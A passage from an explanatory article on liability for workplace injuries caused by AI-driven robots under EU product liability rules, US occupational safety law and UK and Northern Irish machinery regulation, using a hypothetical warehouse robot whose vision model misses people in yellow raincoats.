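|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Unclear | Yes, including AI |
| Is the manufacturer liable for defects that arise after sale? | Normally not | Yes, if they come from something it still controls, such as updates |
| Who has to prove the defect and its link to the injury? | The injured person | Still the injured person, but courts can order disclosure of evidence and presume either point in certain cases |

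Courts have to consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. If a warehouse worker injured by a robot shows that it had left its permitted area, and this broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries, the court would presume that the robot was defective. The manufacturer would then have to rebut that presumption. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the worker may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

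The AI rules for machinery have been delayed, so until the delegated act applies, a worker can't obtain the presumption by showing that a manufacturer broke one of its requirements, for example on training data. The worker would have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements or prove the defect in another way.

The Machinery Regulation requires decision data to be kept for only one year, but an injured person generally has three years to start a claim after learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable. If a worker sues after 18 months, the manufacturer may no longer have the data that would show what the robot detected. The worker's lawyer should therefore ask for the data soon after the accident.

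A manufacturer can generally escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. It should not qualify for this defence merely because it cannot explain a network's individual mistakes. If a model misses people in yellow raincoats, for example, testing it on such people could have revealed the defect.

The directive applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not to employers as users of the machine. National law governs compensation from the employer's side. In Germany, for example, statutory accident insurance pays regardless of fault and largely protects employers from lawsuits. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove.

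### The United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no federal workplace safety rules specifically for AI. Employers have a general duty under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Existing rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance also apply, whether or not the machine uses machine learning.

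To enforce the general duty, the federal safety agency must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A robot hitting a worker is a long-recognised hazard, however the robot chose its route. It may be harder to show that anyone recognised a particular weakness in a model, such as its failure to detect people in yellow raincoats. The general duty can cover new technology without new legislation, but it gives manufacturers much less guidance on what to test before selling a machine.

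Workers' compensation usually pays injured American employees without proof of fault, and in return they generally can't sue their employer. They can still sue the manufacturer of the machine that injured them. After a robotic vehicle killed Robert Williams at a Ford factory in 1979, a jury ordered its maker, Litton Industries, to pay his family $10 million.

The United Kingdom has two sets of machinery rules. In Great Britain, a 1974 law requires employers to protect workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and manufacturers follow regulations based on the EU's old machinery directive. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Machinery Regulation under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit trade arrangement. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, the machinery amendment is the only part of Regulation 2026/1744 that applies there. When the Commission's new AI requirements take effect,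 they will therefore apply to robots sold in Northern Ireland but not to those sold in Great Britain, unless Britain changes its own rules.
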